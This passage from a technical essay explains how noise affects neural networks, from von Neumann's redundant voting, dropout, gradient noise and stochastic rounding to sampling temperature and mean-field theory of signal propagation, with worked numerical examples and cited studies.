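With ε at 1 per cent and inputs that are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the output is wrong 3.7 per cent of the time. Feeding three such outputs into another majority unit reduces the error to 1.4 per cent, and a third round reduces it to 1.1 per cent. The error can't fall below 1 per cent, because the last unit itself fails 1 per cent of the time.

Making three fresh copies would also triple the number of units at every round. Von Neumann solved both problems by replacing each wire with a bundle of, say, 1,000 wires that should all carry the same value, and each unit with 1,000 units working side by side. After each step of the calculation, a layer of majority units samples the bundle three wires at a time and produces a new bundle with fewer errors. A bundle counts as a 1 if nearly all of its wires carry a 1. Individual wires still fail about 1 per cent of the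 time, but the chance that the bundle gives the wrong answer falls exponentially as the bundle gets larger.

This works only if ε is below one in six. Above that, repeated votes drive the error towards 50 per cent, where the bundle carries no information. The failures must also be largely independent, because voting cannot correct a fault that affects every copy in the same way.

In von Neumann's machine, nobody can predict which wires will fail, but the fraction of wires carrying a 1 is enough to predict what the machine does. Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed quantities with a few summary ones that still predict the behaviour. Von Neumann knew which summary to use because he had designed the machine around it, whereas someone who studies a trained network has to find the right summary, if there is one.

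### A signal too weak to cross the threshold

Noise can even make a unit more informative. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 1 and receives a signal of either 0.8 or 0.2. Without noise it never fires, so its output reveals nothing about which signal it received. Gaussian noise changes this:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Firing rate for 0.8 | Firing rate for 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
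| 0.3 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 48% | 44% |

With a standard deviation of 0.3, the stronger signal crosses the threshold when the noise is at least 0.2, which is common, while the weaker one needs noise of at least 0.8. Over ten trials, the unit fires at least once 95 per cent of the time for the strong signal and 4 per cent of the time for the weak one. With a standard deviation of 5, the noise is usually much larger than either signal, and it takes roughly 1,200 trials to tell them apart about as reliably. The gap between the two firing rates on a single trial is widest, at 29 percentage points, when the standard deviation is about 0.47.

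Physicists call this effect stochastic resonance. It depends on the threshold being badly placed. If the threshold were 0.5, a unit without noise would separate the two signals perfectly in a single trial, and any noise would make it worse. So when someone reports that noise helped a network, a better setting might have helped as much without it.

### Input noise as a penalty on steepness

In 1995 Christopher Bishop proved a result about training that shows what a noise-free replacement can look like. Suppose a network with one input x has output f(x) and target y, and the loss is the squared error. During training, we add a small random number ε to the input, with mean zero and variance v. For small ε,

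f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)ε + ½f″(x)ε².

Now subtract y, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single ε average to zero, and ε² averages to v. Leaving out terms of order v² for Gaussian noise, the average loss is

(f(x) − y)² + v·f′(x)² + v·(f(x) − y)·f″(x).

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the slope of the output, so training with noisy inputs favours functions that change little when the input changes a little. With many inputs, f′² becomes the squared length of the gradient, and f″ becomes the sum of the second derivatives.

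The third term can be positive or negative. For f(x) = x² at x = 1 with a target of 1, the error is zero, so the term vanishes and the noise adds 4v. With a target of 0, the noise adds 6v, of which 2v comes from the third term. The term also vanishes wherever the function is straight, which for a ReLU network is everywhere except at its bends. It vanishes on average if the network's output equals the average target for each input, because the errors above and below then cancel. A well-trained network with plenty of data comes close to this, but a network early in training or with little data may not.

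The ReLU unit from the earlier training example has weights 0.5, −1 and 0.4 and a squared error of 1. The squared length of its gradient with respect to its inputs is 0.25 + 1 + 0.16 = 1.41, so input noise with a variance of 0.01 raises the average loss from 1 to 1.0141. We could get the same effect by adding the penalty directly to the loss, without drawing any random numbers.

### Dropout

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. At each training step, the program switches off randomly chosen units, originally half of them. Suppose each input to a linear unit stays on with probability p, and the program divides the surviving inputs by p to make up for the missing ones. Each input xᵢ then becomes xᵢmᵢ/p, where mᵢ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average of mᵢ/p is 1, so the average weighted sum is unchanged. Its variance is p(1 − p)/p², or (1 − p)/p. Since the choices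 are independent, the variances add up, and the unit's output has a variance of

Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²(1 − p)/p.

With a squared loss, dropout increases the average loss by exactly this variance. For a linear unit, dropout therefore penalizes large weights, and the penalty is larger for weights on inputs that are often large. In the three-input example, the products of weights and inputs are 1, −1 and 1.2, and their squares sum to 3.44. The variance is 3.44 with p = 0.5 and 0.38 with p = 0.9.

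The penalty is also smaller when the same total weight is spread across several inputs. If two inputs always have the same value, a weight of 0.5 on each gives the same output as a weight of 1 on one and 0 on the other, but with half the penalty.

When a unit has a bend, as a ReLU does, its average output under dropout can differ from its output without dropout. In the example, p = 0.5 makes all eight patterns of kept and dropped inputs equally likely. The weighted sum plus bias still averages 0.5, but the ReLU turns negative values into zero, which raises the average output to 1.05. Without dropout, the same unit outputs 0.5. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, so the network people use only approximates the average of the networks that dropout produced during training.

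Developers of language models have gradually stopped using dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that dropout switched off 10 per cent of units in influential models such as BERT and GPT-2, while the 2023 report on LLaMA did not mention it. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters with dropout rates of 0, 10 and 30 per cent. The models without dropout did better on every measure of ability, though only marginally on one. Using dropout for just the first 35 per cent of training did not help either. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion parameters that also had no dropout.

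The likely reason is that dropout prevents overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples. Large language models have often seen each text only about once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. The training choices in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) fit this explanation. The researchers used 10 per cent dropout in the attention layers of small models that went through their data ten times, and removed it for larger models with much more data.

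Noise may come back into use as companies run short of new text and train repeatedly on what they have. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 passes, or epochs, over the same 75 million tokens. Its loss on new text fell to 4.015 after 16 epochs, then rose steadily. Replacing 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones delayed this minimum to epoch 28 and lowered it to 3.841. The amount of noise matters. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), dropping 10 per cent of tokens did not fully prevent overfitting, but dropping 30 or 50 per cent did.

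The effect of noise also depends on how often the data repeats. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that randomly splitting the same text into different tokens each time raised the loss at one and four epochs and lowered it at eight and sixteen. Noise is only one remedy, though. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) got large improvements on limited data with a recipe that included weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step without randomness. The best weight decay was 30 times the usual strength.

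Dropout might also affect how easy a network is to analyse. When Liu and colleagues tried to overwrite individual facts in their trained models, one editing method worked better in models trained without dropout, and another worked equally well with or without it. They suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact. That would fit with how the penalty spreads work across inputs, but the evidence is indirect and mixed.

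### Does training need noise?

Most networks learn with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. Suppose there are four examples, and their slopes for one weight are 4, 2, −1 and −1. The true slope is their average, 1, but a random batch of two can give a slope as low as −1 or as high as 3. The difference between a batch's slope and the true slope is the gradient noise. It averages to zero, and its variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size.

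Havlík writes that randomness combined with nonlinearity helps networks avoid local minima, which are weights that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. The Boltzmann example shows that noise can do this. Mathematicians have also found a less obvious effect. When the step size τ is not too large, stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately as if it were minimising

loss + (τ/4) × (average over batches of the squared gradient).

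The average squared gradient of the batches equals the squared gradient of the full loss plus the variance of the gradient noise. So training favours weights for which the loss is flat and the batches give similar gradients. This resembles Bishop's penalty, but it concerns how the loss changes with the weights rather than how the output changes with the inputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a collection in which the only snowy pictures show huskies, so a network may learn to associate snow with dogs. Batches without those pictures do not support the association, and with large enough steps they can move the weights away from it.

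Since this penalty has a formula, a program can also apply it without random batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, did this with a standard image network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They used all 50,000 training images at every step, and improved the method in stages:

| Training method | Accuracy on new images |
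|---|---|
| Random batches of 128 | 95.70% |
| All images at once, same settings | 75.42% |
| All images, ten times as many passes and a gentler schedule | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of each step's gradient | 93.85% |
| The same, with the penalty and twice the step size | 95.68% |

The program still flipped and cropped the images at random. To remove this randomness too, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image in advance and kept them fixed. With only the starting weights still random, accuracy was 95.11 per cent, compared with 95.20 per cent for random batches of the same images.

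Adding one simple kind of noise to the untuned full-batch method lowered its accuracy to 61 per cent, and adding another raised it only to 79 per cent. The benefit of random batches therefore depends on the particular form of the noise, not on randomness in general, and an explicit penalty can replace that noise.

These experiments show that gradient noise is not necessary for good results, at least for image networks on this dataset. Random batches still save a lot of computation, since the full-batch method needed ten times as many passes through the data.

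Some later work appears to contradict this. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports 85.52 per cent accuracy with batches of 32 and only 32.71 per cent with all the data at once, and treats the difference as evidence that randomness is critical. But the full-batch network did not fit even its training data well, so it scored badly mostly because it had not finished learning. Geiping and colleagues had a similar gap before they changed the settings. The 2026 paper's comparison of batches of 32 with batches of 2,048 is more convincing. The smaller batches gave 2.25 percentage points better accuracy, although all of these networks fitted their training data perfectly. That suggests the noise affected which solution training found, but it does not show that only noise could have done so.

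For language models, the effect of small-batch noise depends on the number of passes through the data, as the effect of dropout does. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared batch sizes for image and language networks. When the data repeated, small, noisy batches often ended with better results. When the networks saw each example only once or nearly so, larger batches did better at every number of steps. In one test, the researchers switched a network from small batches to large ones during training. Its loss quickly dropped and then followed, sometimes after a delay, nearly the same curve as that of a network trained with large batches from the start. This suggests that the noise had not led training to a very different kind of solution.

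The rule that noise favours flat solutions may also fail for Adam, the method that trains most language models. Adam adjusts each weight using running averages of earlier gradients and of their squares. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026, *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*) calculated that averaging the squares over more steps pushes training towards steeper solutions with large batches, but can push it towards flatter ones with small batches. Their experiments with language models supported the prediction.

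Gradient noise can therefore influence which network training produces, so it is relevant to learning opacity. It is a poor explanation for prediction opacity. Geiping and colleagues trained networks without random batches, using the same architecture and as many weights as usual, and nothing in their method makes those weights easier to read.

### Rounding at random

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so they must often round. Ordinary rounding picks the nearest available value, while stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. If z lies between neighbouring available values a and b, with a < b, stochastic rounding gives b with probability (z − a)/(b − a) and a otherwise. The average result is exactly z.

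Stochastic rounding helps most when a program adds up many small numbers. Suppose a weight is 0.50, the computer can store only multiples of 0.01, and each training step should add 0.001. Ordinary rounding returns the weight to 0.50 every time. Stochastic rounding raises it by 0.01 in about one step out of ten, so after 100 steps it has risen by the correct amount, 0.1, on average. El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026), in *What is New in Stochastic Rounding*, report that the worst-case error in a sum of n numbers grows in proportion to n with ordinary rounding. With stochastic rounding, the error grows only in proportion to the square root of n, with high probability.

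This matters because companies now train some language models with 4-bit numbers to speed up the calculations and save memory. The usual 4-bit format can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. In NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, each group of 16 numbers also shares a more precise scaling factor. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58 per cent on a difficult knowledge test, against 62.62 per cent for a version trained with 8-bit numbers.

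Stochastic rounding was essential for the gradients in that model, but NVIDIA advises against it for the forward pass. For example, ordinary rounding turns 2.2 into 2, which gives a squared error of 0.04. Stochastic rounding gives 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, which is right on average but has a larger average squared error of 0.16. The larger error is acceptable for gradients because training adds up a great many of them and random errors tend to cancel, while a consistent error keeps pushing the weights the wrong way. In a forward pass, errors have much less opportunity to cancel before the next nonlinearity.

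*Quartet II* (2026), a paper on improving the method, states that every existing 4-bit training method its researchers knew of used stochastic rounding. NVIDIA has since used it on a much larger scale, to train a model with 550 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic with stochastically rounded gradients (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). When NVIDIA switched copies of the model to 16-bit numbers at three points in training, the loss improved by less than 0.4 per cent on average.

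A small difference in loss can hide a larger difference in how well a model learns facts, though. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small transformers on invented biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times. A fact had to appear 1.32 times as often for an NVFP4 model to recall it as well as a 16-bit model did, although their losses differed by only half a per cent. When the biographies were mixed into ordinary web text, the figure rose to 1.52 and the difference in loss to 2 per cent. Frequent words and facts dominate the average loss, so it barely reflects how well a model learns rare ones.

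Lu and Zhang also added noise with an average of zero to the gradients of a 16-bit model. This reproduced the loss in learning caused by rounding only the gradient calculations. Noise that averages zero still does harm, partly because Adam divides each step by an estimate of the gradient's typical size. Let v be the average squared gradient and s² the variance of the added noise. Adam then divides by √(v + s²) instead of √v, so every step is smaller. If s² equals v, each appearance of a fact counts for only 71 per cent as much. The noise also takes up a larger share of each step. A higher learning rate makes up for the smaller steps, but it amplifies the noise along with the signal, and in their experiments it did not recover the lost learning. The models had at most about 100 million parameters, so we can't tell from them how large the loss is for a model the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

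### Temperature and the choice of the next token

After training, the most visible randomness in a language model is in the choice of the next token. At a temperature T, a token with a score, or logit, of ℓᵢ has the probability

pᵢ = e^(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(ℓⱼ/T).

This is the Boltzmann machine's formula, with the score in place of negative energy. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

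| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top token, and a very high one makes all tokens almost equally likely. The tokens stay in the same order of probability because temperature only scales the differences between their scores.

With two tokens, the formula reduces to sigmoid((ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)/T), the firing probability of a stochastic unit. Choosing among many tokens still involves a noisy threshold. If the program adds a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution with scale T to each score and picks the token with the highest total, it chooses each token with exactly the probability in the formula. The difference between two of these random numbers has the logistic distribution from the start of the derivation.

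Havlík mentions two other common settings, top-k and top-p. With top-k sampling, the program chooses only from the k tokens with the highest scores. With top-p sampling, it chooses from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at a temperature of 1, the first two tokens have a combined probability of 91 per cent, so a top-p setting of 0.9 would exclude the third. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to 73 and 27 per cent. Both settings prevent the very unlikely choices that would otherwise turn up occasionally in a long text.

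Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single unusual choice can change everything that follows. If every step of a 100-token answer had the probabilities in the table's first row, the top token would have a nearly 87 per cent chance of being chosen at each step, but only about a one in 1.6 million chance of being chosen at all 100. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing at random, although small differences in rounding can still lead two runs of the same model to different answers.

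## Theory: how signals spread through large random networks

A small rounding difference can fade within a few layers of a network or grow until it changes the answer. If the weights are random, we can calculate which will happen without knowing any individual weight. Nearly all training starts from random weights, so the same calculation helps to predict which networks will train.

Physicists call the method mean-field theory. Each unit in a wide layer adds up many inputs, each multiplied by its own random weight. A sum of many small independent random terms follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Because every unit has its own weights, the sums across a layer behave like independent draws from the same bell curve. No one can predict whether a particular unit's sum will be positive, but in a layer of a million units, very close to half of the sums will be. A few averages therefore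 describe the layer, and the same averages for the next layer can be calculated from them. Von Neumann had to build such a summary into his machine, but a wide random network has one because its weights are independent.

### Two inputs in a network of sign units

The simplest case is the sign unit, a threshold unit that outputs +1 if its weighted sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Suppose every layer has n sign units, there are no biases, and the weights have mean zero and variance 1/n. Each input is +1 or −1, so its square is 1, and the weighted sum of n inputs has variance 1.

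The overlap, c, between two inputs to the network is the average product of their corresponding entries. It is 1 if the inputs agree everywhere and 0 if they agree in half the places. Two inputs of 1,000 entries that differ in ten places have an overlap of (990 − 10)/1,000 = 0.98.

We can picture the two lists as arrows of equal length with an angle θ between them, where cos θ = c. A unit's weights define a flat boundary through the point where the arrows start, and the unit responds differently to the two inputs if the boundary passes between the arrows. The boundary's direction is random, so this happens with probability θ/π. The overlap between the layer's two responses is therefore

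1 − 2θ/π = (2/π)·arcsin(c).

Applying this formula repeatedly gives the overlap after each layer:

| Layer | Overlap | Units that differ, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.98 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 163 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 264 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 344 |

After this, the overlap shrinks towards zero by slightly more than a third per layer. The number of differing units in the first layer is typically within about 8 of the predicted 64. With a million units per layer and the same overlap, this number is typically within 0.4 per cent of the prediction. Which units differ depends entirely on the particular random weights.

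Small differences grow by the largest factor. If one input in 100 changes, about 6.4 per cent of the units in the next layer change. If one in 10,000 changes, about 0.64 per cent do, which is 64 times the original difference. This happens because the changes to a unit's sum have random signs, so their total typically grows in proportion to the square root of their number. A unit flips when that total pushes its sum past zero. The same effect appears in the overlap formula, whose slope, (2/π)/√(1 − c²), becomes infinite as c approaches 1.

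Independent noise in each unit makes the slope finite. Suppose we add noise of variance v to every sum, drawn afresh for each input. The two sums then have a variance of 1 + v, but the part they share is no larger than before, so their correlation falls from c to c/(1 + v). The new overlap is

(2/π)·arcsin(c/(1 + v)).

With v = 0.1, the slope at c = 1 is only 1.39. But even two identical inputs now give different responses:

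| Layer | Overlap for identical inputs | Overlap for inputs that start at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The noise has made the network less sensitive to a small change in its input, but mostly by drowning the change out.

### Order and chaos

A smooth activation function φ has a finite slope everywhere, so small differences can shrink as well as grow. Suppose two inputs produce sums in one layer that differ slightly, by uⱼ for unit j. The unit's output then differs by about φ′(hⱼ)uⱼ, where hⱼ is its sum. The next layer multiplies these differences by independent random weights and adds them up. From one layer to the next, the average squared difference is therefore multiplied by a growth factor

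χ = n × (variance of each weight) × (average of φ′²).

Nearby inputs become more alike from layer to layer if χ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and move apart if χ is above 1 (the chaotic phase). The tent network also magnifies small differences, but only because somebody chose its weights to do so.

Physicists first found this transition in networks whose units all feed into one another. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, gave each pair of units two independent random weights, one for each direction. Such a network need not settle down, unlike a Hopfield network, which uses the same weight both ways. The paper's theory, which is exact for infinitely many units, predicts that activity becomes stationary when the gain, which measures how strongly the units drive one another, is below a critical value, and chaotic when it is above. Pazó (2024), in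 *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, showed that the form of the transition depends on the activation function. With the usual S-shaped curve, chaos starts out weak and strengthens gradually. If the function is less steep at zero than just to either side, chaos appears suddenly at full strength.

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) applied the theory to layered networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. Their simulations of networks with 1,000 units per layer and an S-shaped activation function closely matched the formulas. The typical size of the sums settled within about four layers, while the overlap between two inputs took about 20. Biases tend to make responses more alike, because each unit adds the same bias for both inputs. With moderately large weights, the overlap therefore settled between 0 and 1,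 and only much larger weights reduced it to zero.

They also fed in a circle of inputs and followed its shape through the layers. In the chaotic phase, the circle became a tangled curve whose length grew exponentially with depth. In a network with a single hidden layer, the curve's length, suitably scaled, can grow only with the square root of the width, so such a network cannot match a deep one at any reasonable width.

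The exponential growth occurs in networks of S-shaped units whose weights are large enough for chaos, so it doesn't contradict Hanin and Rolnick's result that a line through a typical ReLU network crosses only moderately many pieces. Developers usually start a ReLU network with weights that keep differences from growing.

### Why ReLU weights start with a variance of 2/n

The growth factor leads directly to that starting choice. A ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. In a random network without biases, the sums are symmetric around zero, so the average squared slope is 1/2. Then

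χ = n × (variance of each weight) × 1/2,

which equals 1 when the variance is 2/n. Kaiming He and colleagues recommended this value in 2015, and it remains the usual choice for ReLU networks.

The average squared size of the signal changes by the same factor, because half of the sums pass through unchanged and the other half become zero. With a variance of 1/n, the squared size halves at every layer, and after 50 layers it is about a million-billionth of its original value. With a variance of 3/n, it grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, and after 50 layers it is more than 600 million times its original value.

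Noise changes the right variance for a network's initial weights. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) gives this variance as 2/(μn), where μ is the mean square of the random number that multiplies each signal. For dropout that keeps each unit with probability p, μ is 1/p, so if dropout switches off half the units, the variance should be 1/n.

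The weight variance affects only the size of the signals in a ReLU network without biases, and has no effect on the angle between two inputs. The same kind of calculation as for sign units gives the overlap after a layer as

[√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π,

where c is now the cosine of the angle between the inputs. Two inputs at right angles start with an overlap of 0, and the next four layers give 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68. So a deep random network of sign units gradually loses the information that two inputs were similar, while a deep random ReLU network loses the information that they were different.

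### How deep a network can train

Training requires information to travel in both directions, since the input must affect the output and the error must affect the early weights. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the average squared slope of the loss is multiplied by the same growth factor, χ, at each layer on the way back. Over 240 layers, a χ of 0.9 shrinks it by a factor of about 100 billion, and a χ of 1.1 enlarges it by a factor of nearly 9 billion. They measured slopes in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units, and the results agreed well with the theory except close to χ = 1, where the limited width mattered.

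The difference between an overlap and its final value shrinks exponentially with depth. Schoenholz and colleagues defined a depth scale, ξ, as the number of layers over which the difference falls by a factor of about 2.7. In the ordered phase,

ξ = −1/ln χ.

Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers, with many different starting variances, on handwritten digits and on the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10. Networks trained successfully if their depth was no more than about six depth scales. This limit is about 57 layers for χ = 0.9, where ξ is 9.5, and about 600 layers for χ = 0.99. At six depth scales, the difference between two inputs has shrunk by a factor of about 400. The theory doesn't explain why the limit is at six, and they left this question open.

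Dropout applies a different random pattern to each input, so even identical inputs drift apart, as in the noisy sign network. This keeps the depth scale finite at every weight variance. When Schoenholz and colleagues switched off 1 per cent of the units, networks deeper than about 100 layers no longer trained.

These are strong results because a formula about untrained networks predicted which ones would learn, without using the data or any individual weight. However, the theory covers fully connected layers with bounded activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. Transformers also have residual connections, which let the signal bypass each layer by adding the layer's input to its output. Theorists can extend the method to such networks by scaling down each layer's contribution as the depth grows. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026)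 note that scaling it by 1/depth and by 1/√depth leads transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and that it is not yet clear which is more important to study.

### How noise can suppress chaos

Noise that differs between two runs pushes their responses apart, but noise shared by both can bring them together. Suppose a network's units pass sums between −1 and 1 unchanged and clip the rest to −1 or 1. With a weight variance of 2/n and no biases, the sums settle at a standard deviation of about 1.03. About 67 per cent of them lie between −1 and 1, where the slope is 1, so the growth factor is 2 × 0.67 = 1.34. The network is chaotic because this factor is above 1.

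Adding noise with a variance of 2.5 to every sum, using the same random numbers in both runs, raises the standard deviation to 2 and leaves only 38 per cent of the sums in the sloping part. The growth factor falls to 0.77, so two slightly different inputs produce increasingly similar responses. The noise has pushed most units so far into the flat parts of their activation function that a small change in their sum no longer changes their output.

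In 1992, Molgedey, Schuchhardt and Schuster found that noise can suppress chaos in a random network. According to *Effect of noise on coupled chaotic systems*, their network was chaotic above a gain of 1 without noise, and adding noise raised this critical gain. To define chaos in a noisy network, researchers follow two copies of it that receive identical noise, as in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (2016). If the copies start in different states but converge to the same activity, the network is not chaotic, however irregular that activity looks.

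The effect depends on the share of units that receive the outside signal. *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023) reports that below a critical share, the chaos persists however strong the input is. The critical share depends only on how chaotic the network is without input.

Noise can also split the transition in two. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba, 2026) shows that, when successive values of the noise are correlated, there is a range of weight scales in which the network is locally unstable, yet two copies given the same noise still converge. Without noise, the correlation time of the network's activity becomes infinite at the edge of chaos. Internal noise limits it to a value proportional to one over the square root of the noise strength, so noise that is 100 times weaker allows correlations to last ten times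 as long.

### What changes when training begins

Training makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so the simple mean-field argument no longer applies. Theorists have two main alternatives, and the choice depends on how the network scales its output.

Suppose a network sums the contributions of n hidden units, each about 1 in size with a random sign, and training has to change the output by 1. If the output is the sum divided by √n, then with 10,000 units each contribution only has to change by 0.01. If it is the sum divided by n, each contribution has to change by 1. With the √n scaling, an infinitely wide network can therefore learn while its individual weights hardly move, which theorists call lazy training. With the n scaling, the units themselves must change, which theorists call rich training or feature learning.

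Lazy training is simple enough to solve exactly. The ReLU unit from the first training example shows how one step works. The step that raised its output for the inputs 2, 1 and 3 by 0.3 also raised the output for 2, 1 and 6, from 1.7 to 2.18, although that example took no part in the training. For a ReLU with a positive sum, the slopes of the output with respect to the weights are the inputs themselves, and the slope for the bias is 1. Multiplying the two examples' slopes in pairs and adding them up gives

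2×2 + 1×1 + 3×6 + 1×1 = 24.

Each weight had moved by 0.02 times its slope, and 0.02 × 24 is 0.48, which is how much the second output rose. The 24 is a value of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example affects the output for another. In an infinitely wide lazy network, the kernel doesn't change during training, so theorists can calculate the final output for any input.

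Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that a fixed kernel, though simple, cannot describe feature learning, in which a network reorganises its internal responses to suit the data. To describe feature learning, theorists follow the distribution of all the units' weights, or replace the whole network with one typical unit that responds to noise and to its own past. For one kind of noisy gradient descent, and under fairly strong assumptions, theorists have proved that the difference per unit between a network with N units and the infinite one shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The noise in that theorem is the same in every direction, unlike the noise from random batches.

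Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 ReLU units that learned to copy a network of three. They varied only the number by which they multiplied the larger network's output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the units' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target units. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

This theory helps developers choose a learning rate for a very large model, where trying many rates is impractical. It shows how to scale the weights and step sizes with width so that the best learning rate for a small model remains nearly the best for a large one. In transformers trained on Wikipedia text, the best rate stayed almost constant across widths with this scaling, but fell with width under the standard scaling. Simon and colleagues caution that the theory describes the limit of very large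 width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary sizes.

### Weight patterns that appear during training

de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025), in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, set out to derive a large-scale pattern in the weights from the rule for updating them. A network's output depends on the products of the weights along each path from input to output. The slope for one weight is therefore proportional to the other weights on its paths, so a large weight makes its neighbours grow faster. This coupling is strongest between weights that share a unit.

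They measured how well connected a unit is by multiplying two shares: its share of all the weight coming into its layer, and its share of all the weight going out, ignoring signs. In a layer of ten equal units, each has a connectivity r of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Near this uniform state, their equation for unit j simplifies to

rate of change of rⱼ = rⱼ × (cⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ√rᵢ).

Here cⱼ is the unit's tendency to grow, which depends on the neighbouring layers. The sum is a weighted average of c across the layer, so a unit's connectivity grows if its c is above the average and shrinks if it is below. If one of the ten units has a c of 1.1 and the others have 1, the average is 1.01. That unit's connectivity then grows by 9 per cent per unit of time, while that of the others shrinks by 1 per cent. Strong units also strengthen their connections to strong units in the next layer, which should produce channels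 of large weights from input to output. Later in training, these channels should alternately widen and narrow from layer to layer.

The derivation assumes squared error, ReLU units, one output unit, and starting weights with a small mean and spread. De Jong and colleagues tested it by training 500 networks on each of four datasets: artificial clusters, handwritten digits, wine quality and Californian house prices. The hidden layers they examined had about ten units each. Both predicted patterns appeared in all four datasets. As predicted, the channels also faded when the starting weights were more spread out.

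They conclude that the patterns arise independently of the training data, but the tests only partly support this. Most of the analysis used networks with above-median accuracy, and the channels were missing from networks with an accuracy below 20 per cent. The pattern may not depend on which data a network learns, but it does seem to depend on the network learning something. Some networks without channels were still accurate, so learning doesn't always require them.

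The starting weights were also unusually small, between −0.05 and 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.029. For a layer with ten inputs, the usual variance of 2/n gives a standard deviation of 0.45, near the upper end of the range over which de Jong and colleagues saw the channels fade. The work shows that simple update rules can produce large-scale order in a network, but there is little reason yet to expect these channels in networks with ordinary starting weights.

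### The function a particular network learns

Mean-field theory accurately describes the average behaviour of random sign networks, but it doesn't distinguish between two networks with different seeds. In the earlier example, both networks will show about 64 differing units in the first layer. But if each has a single output unit, they will agree on a given input only half the time.

Schoenholz and colleagues' training experiments show a similar limitation. The theory explains why training worked, but not why the networks generalised so much better on one image collection than on the other. The depth limit was the same for both collections, and the networks that trained successfully fitted all of their training images, but they classified 98 per cent of new digits correctly and 55 per cent of new CIFAR-10 images.

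The theory of lazy training does use the particular data, and it gives an explicit, exact formula for the learned function as a weighted sum of kernel values, with one term for each training example. With a million examples, every prediction is a sum of a million terms, and someone who wanted to know which features of a picture made the network answer "cat" would still have to find them in that sum. Rich training is closer to what successful networks do, but its theory is most complete when researchers invent the data themselves, as in the example with three target units. Because the researchers chose those units, they can check whether the network found them.

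Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging, and that the main obstacle to it is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". They mean that nothing about training is hidden, so in Stein and Raidl's terms, this complexity is a large part of learning opacity. They expect the theory to predict overall quantities such as the loss, but accept that it will be too low-level to explain by itself what a network's internal features mean. They also list a theory of natural data as an open problem. The equations for rich training need a mathematical description of the data's structure, and nobody has an adequate one for ordinary text or photographs.

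## Theory: how hard it is to compute an explanation

Running a network is quick, but working out which input features led to its output may take far more steps. Complexity theorists can measure this difference only after someone has chosen a precise question for the explanation to answer, and the results depend heavily on that question.

### P, NP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P

Suppose a network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1. A method that takes 100² steps needs only 10,000, while a method that tries every combination of inputs needs about 10³⁰. Theorists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that have a fast method.

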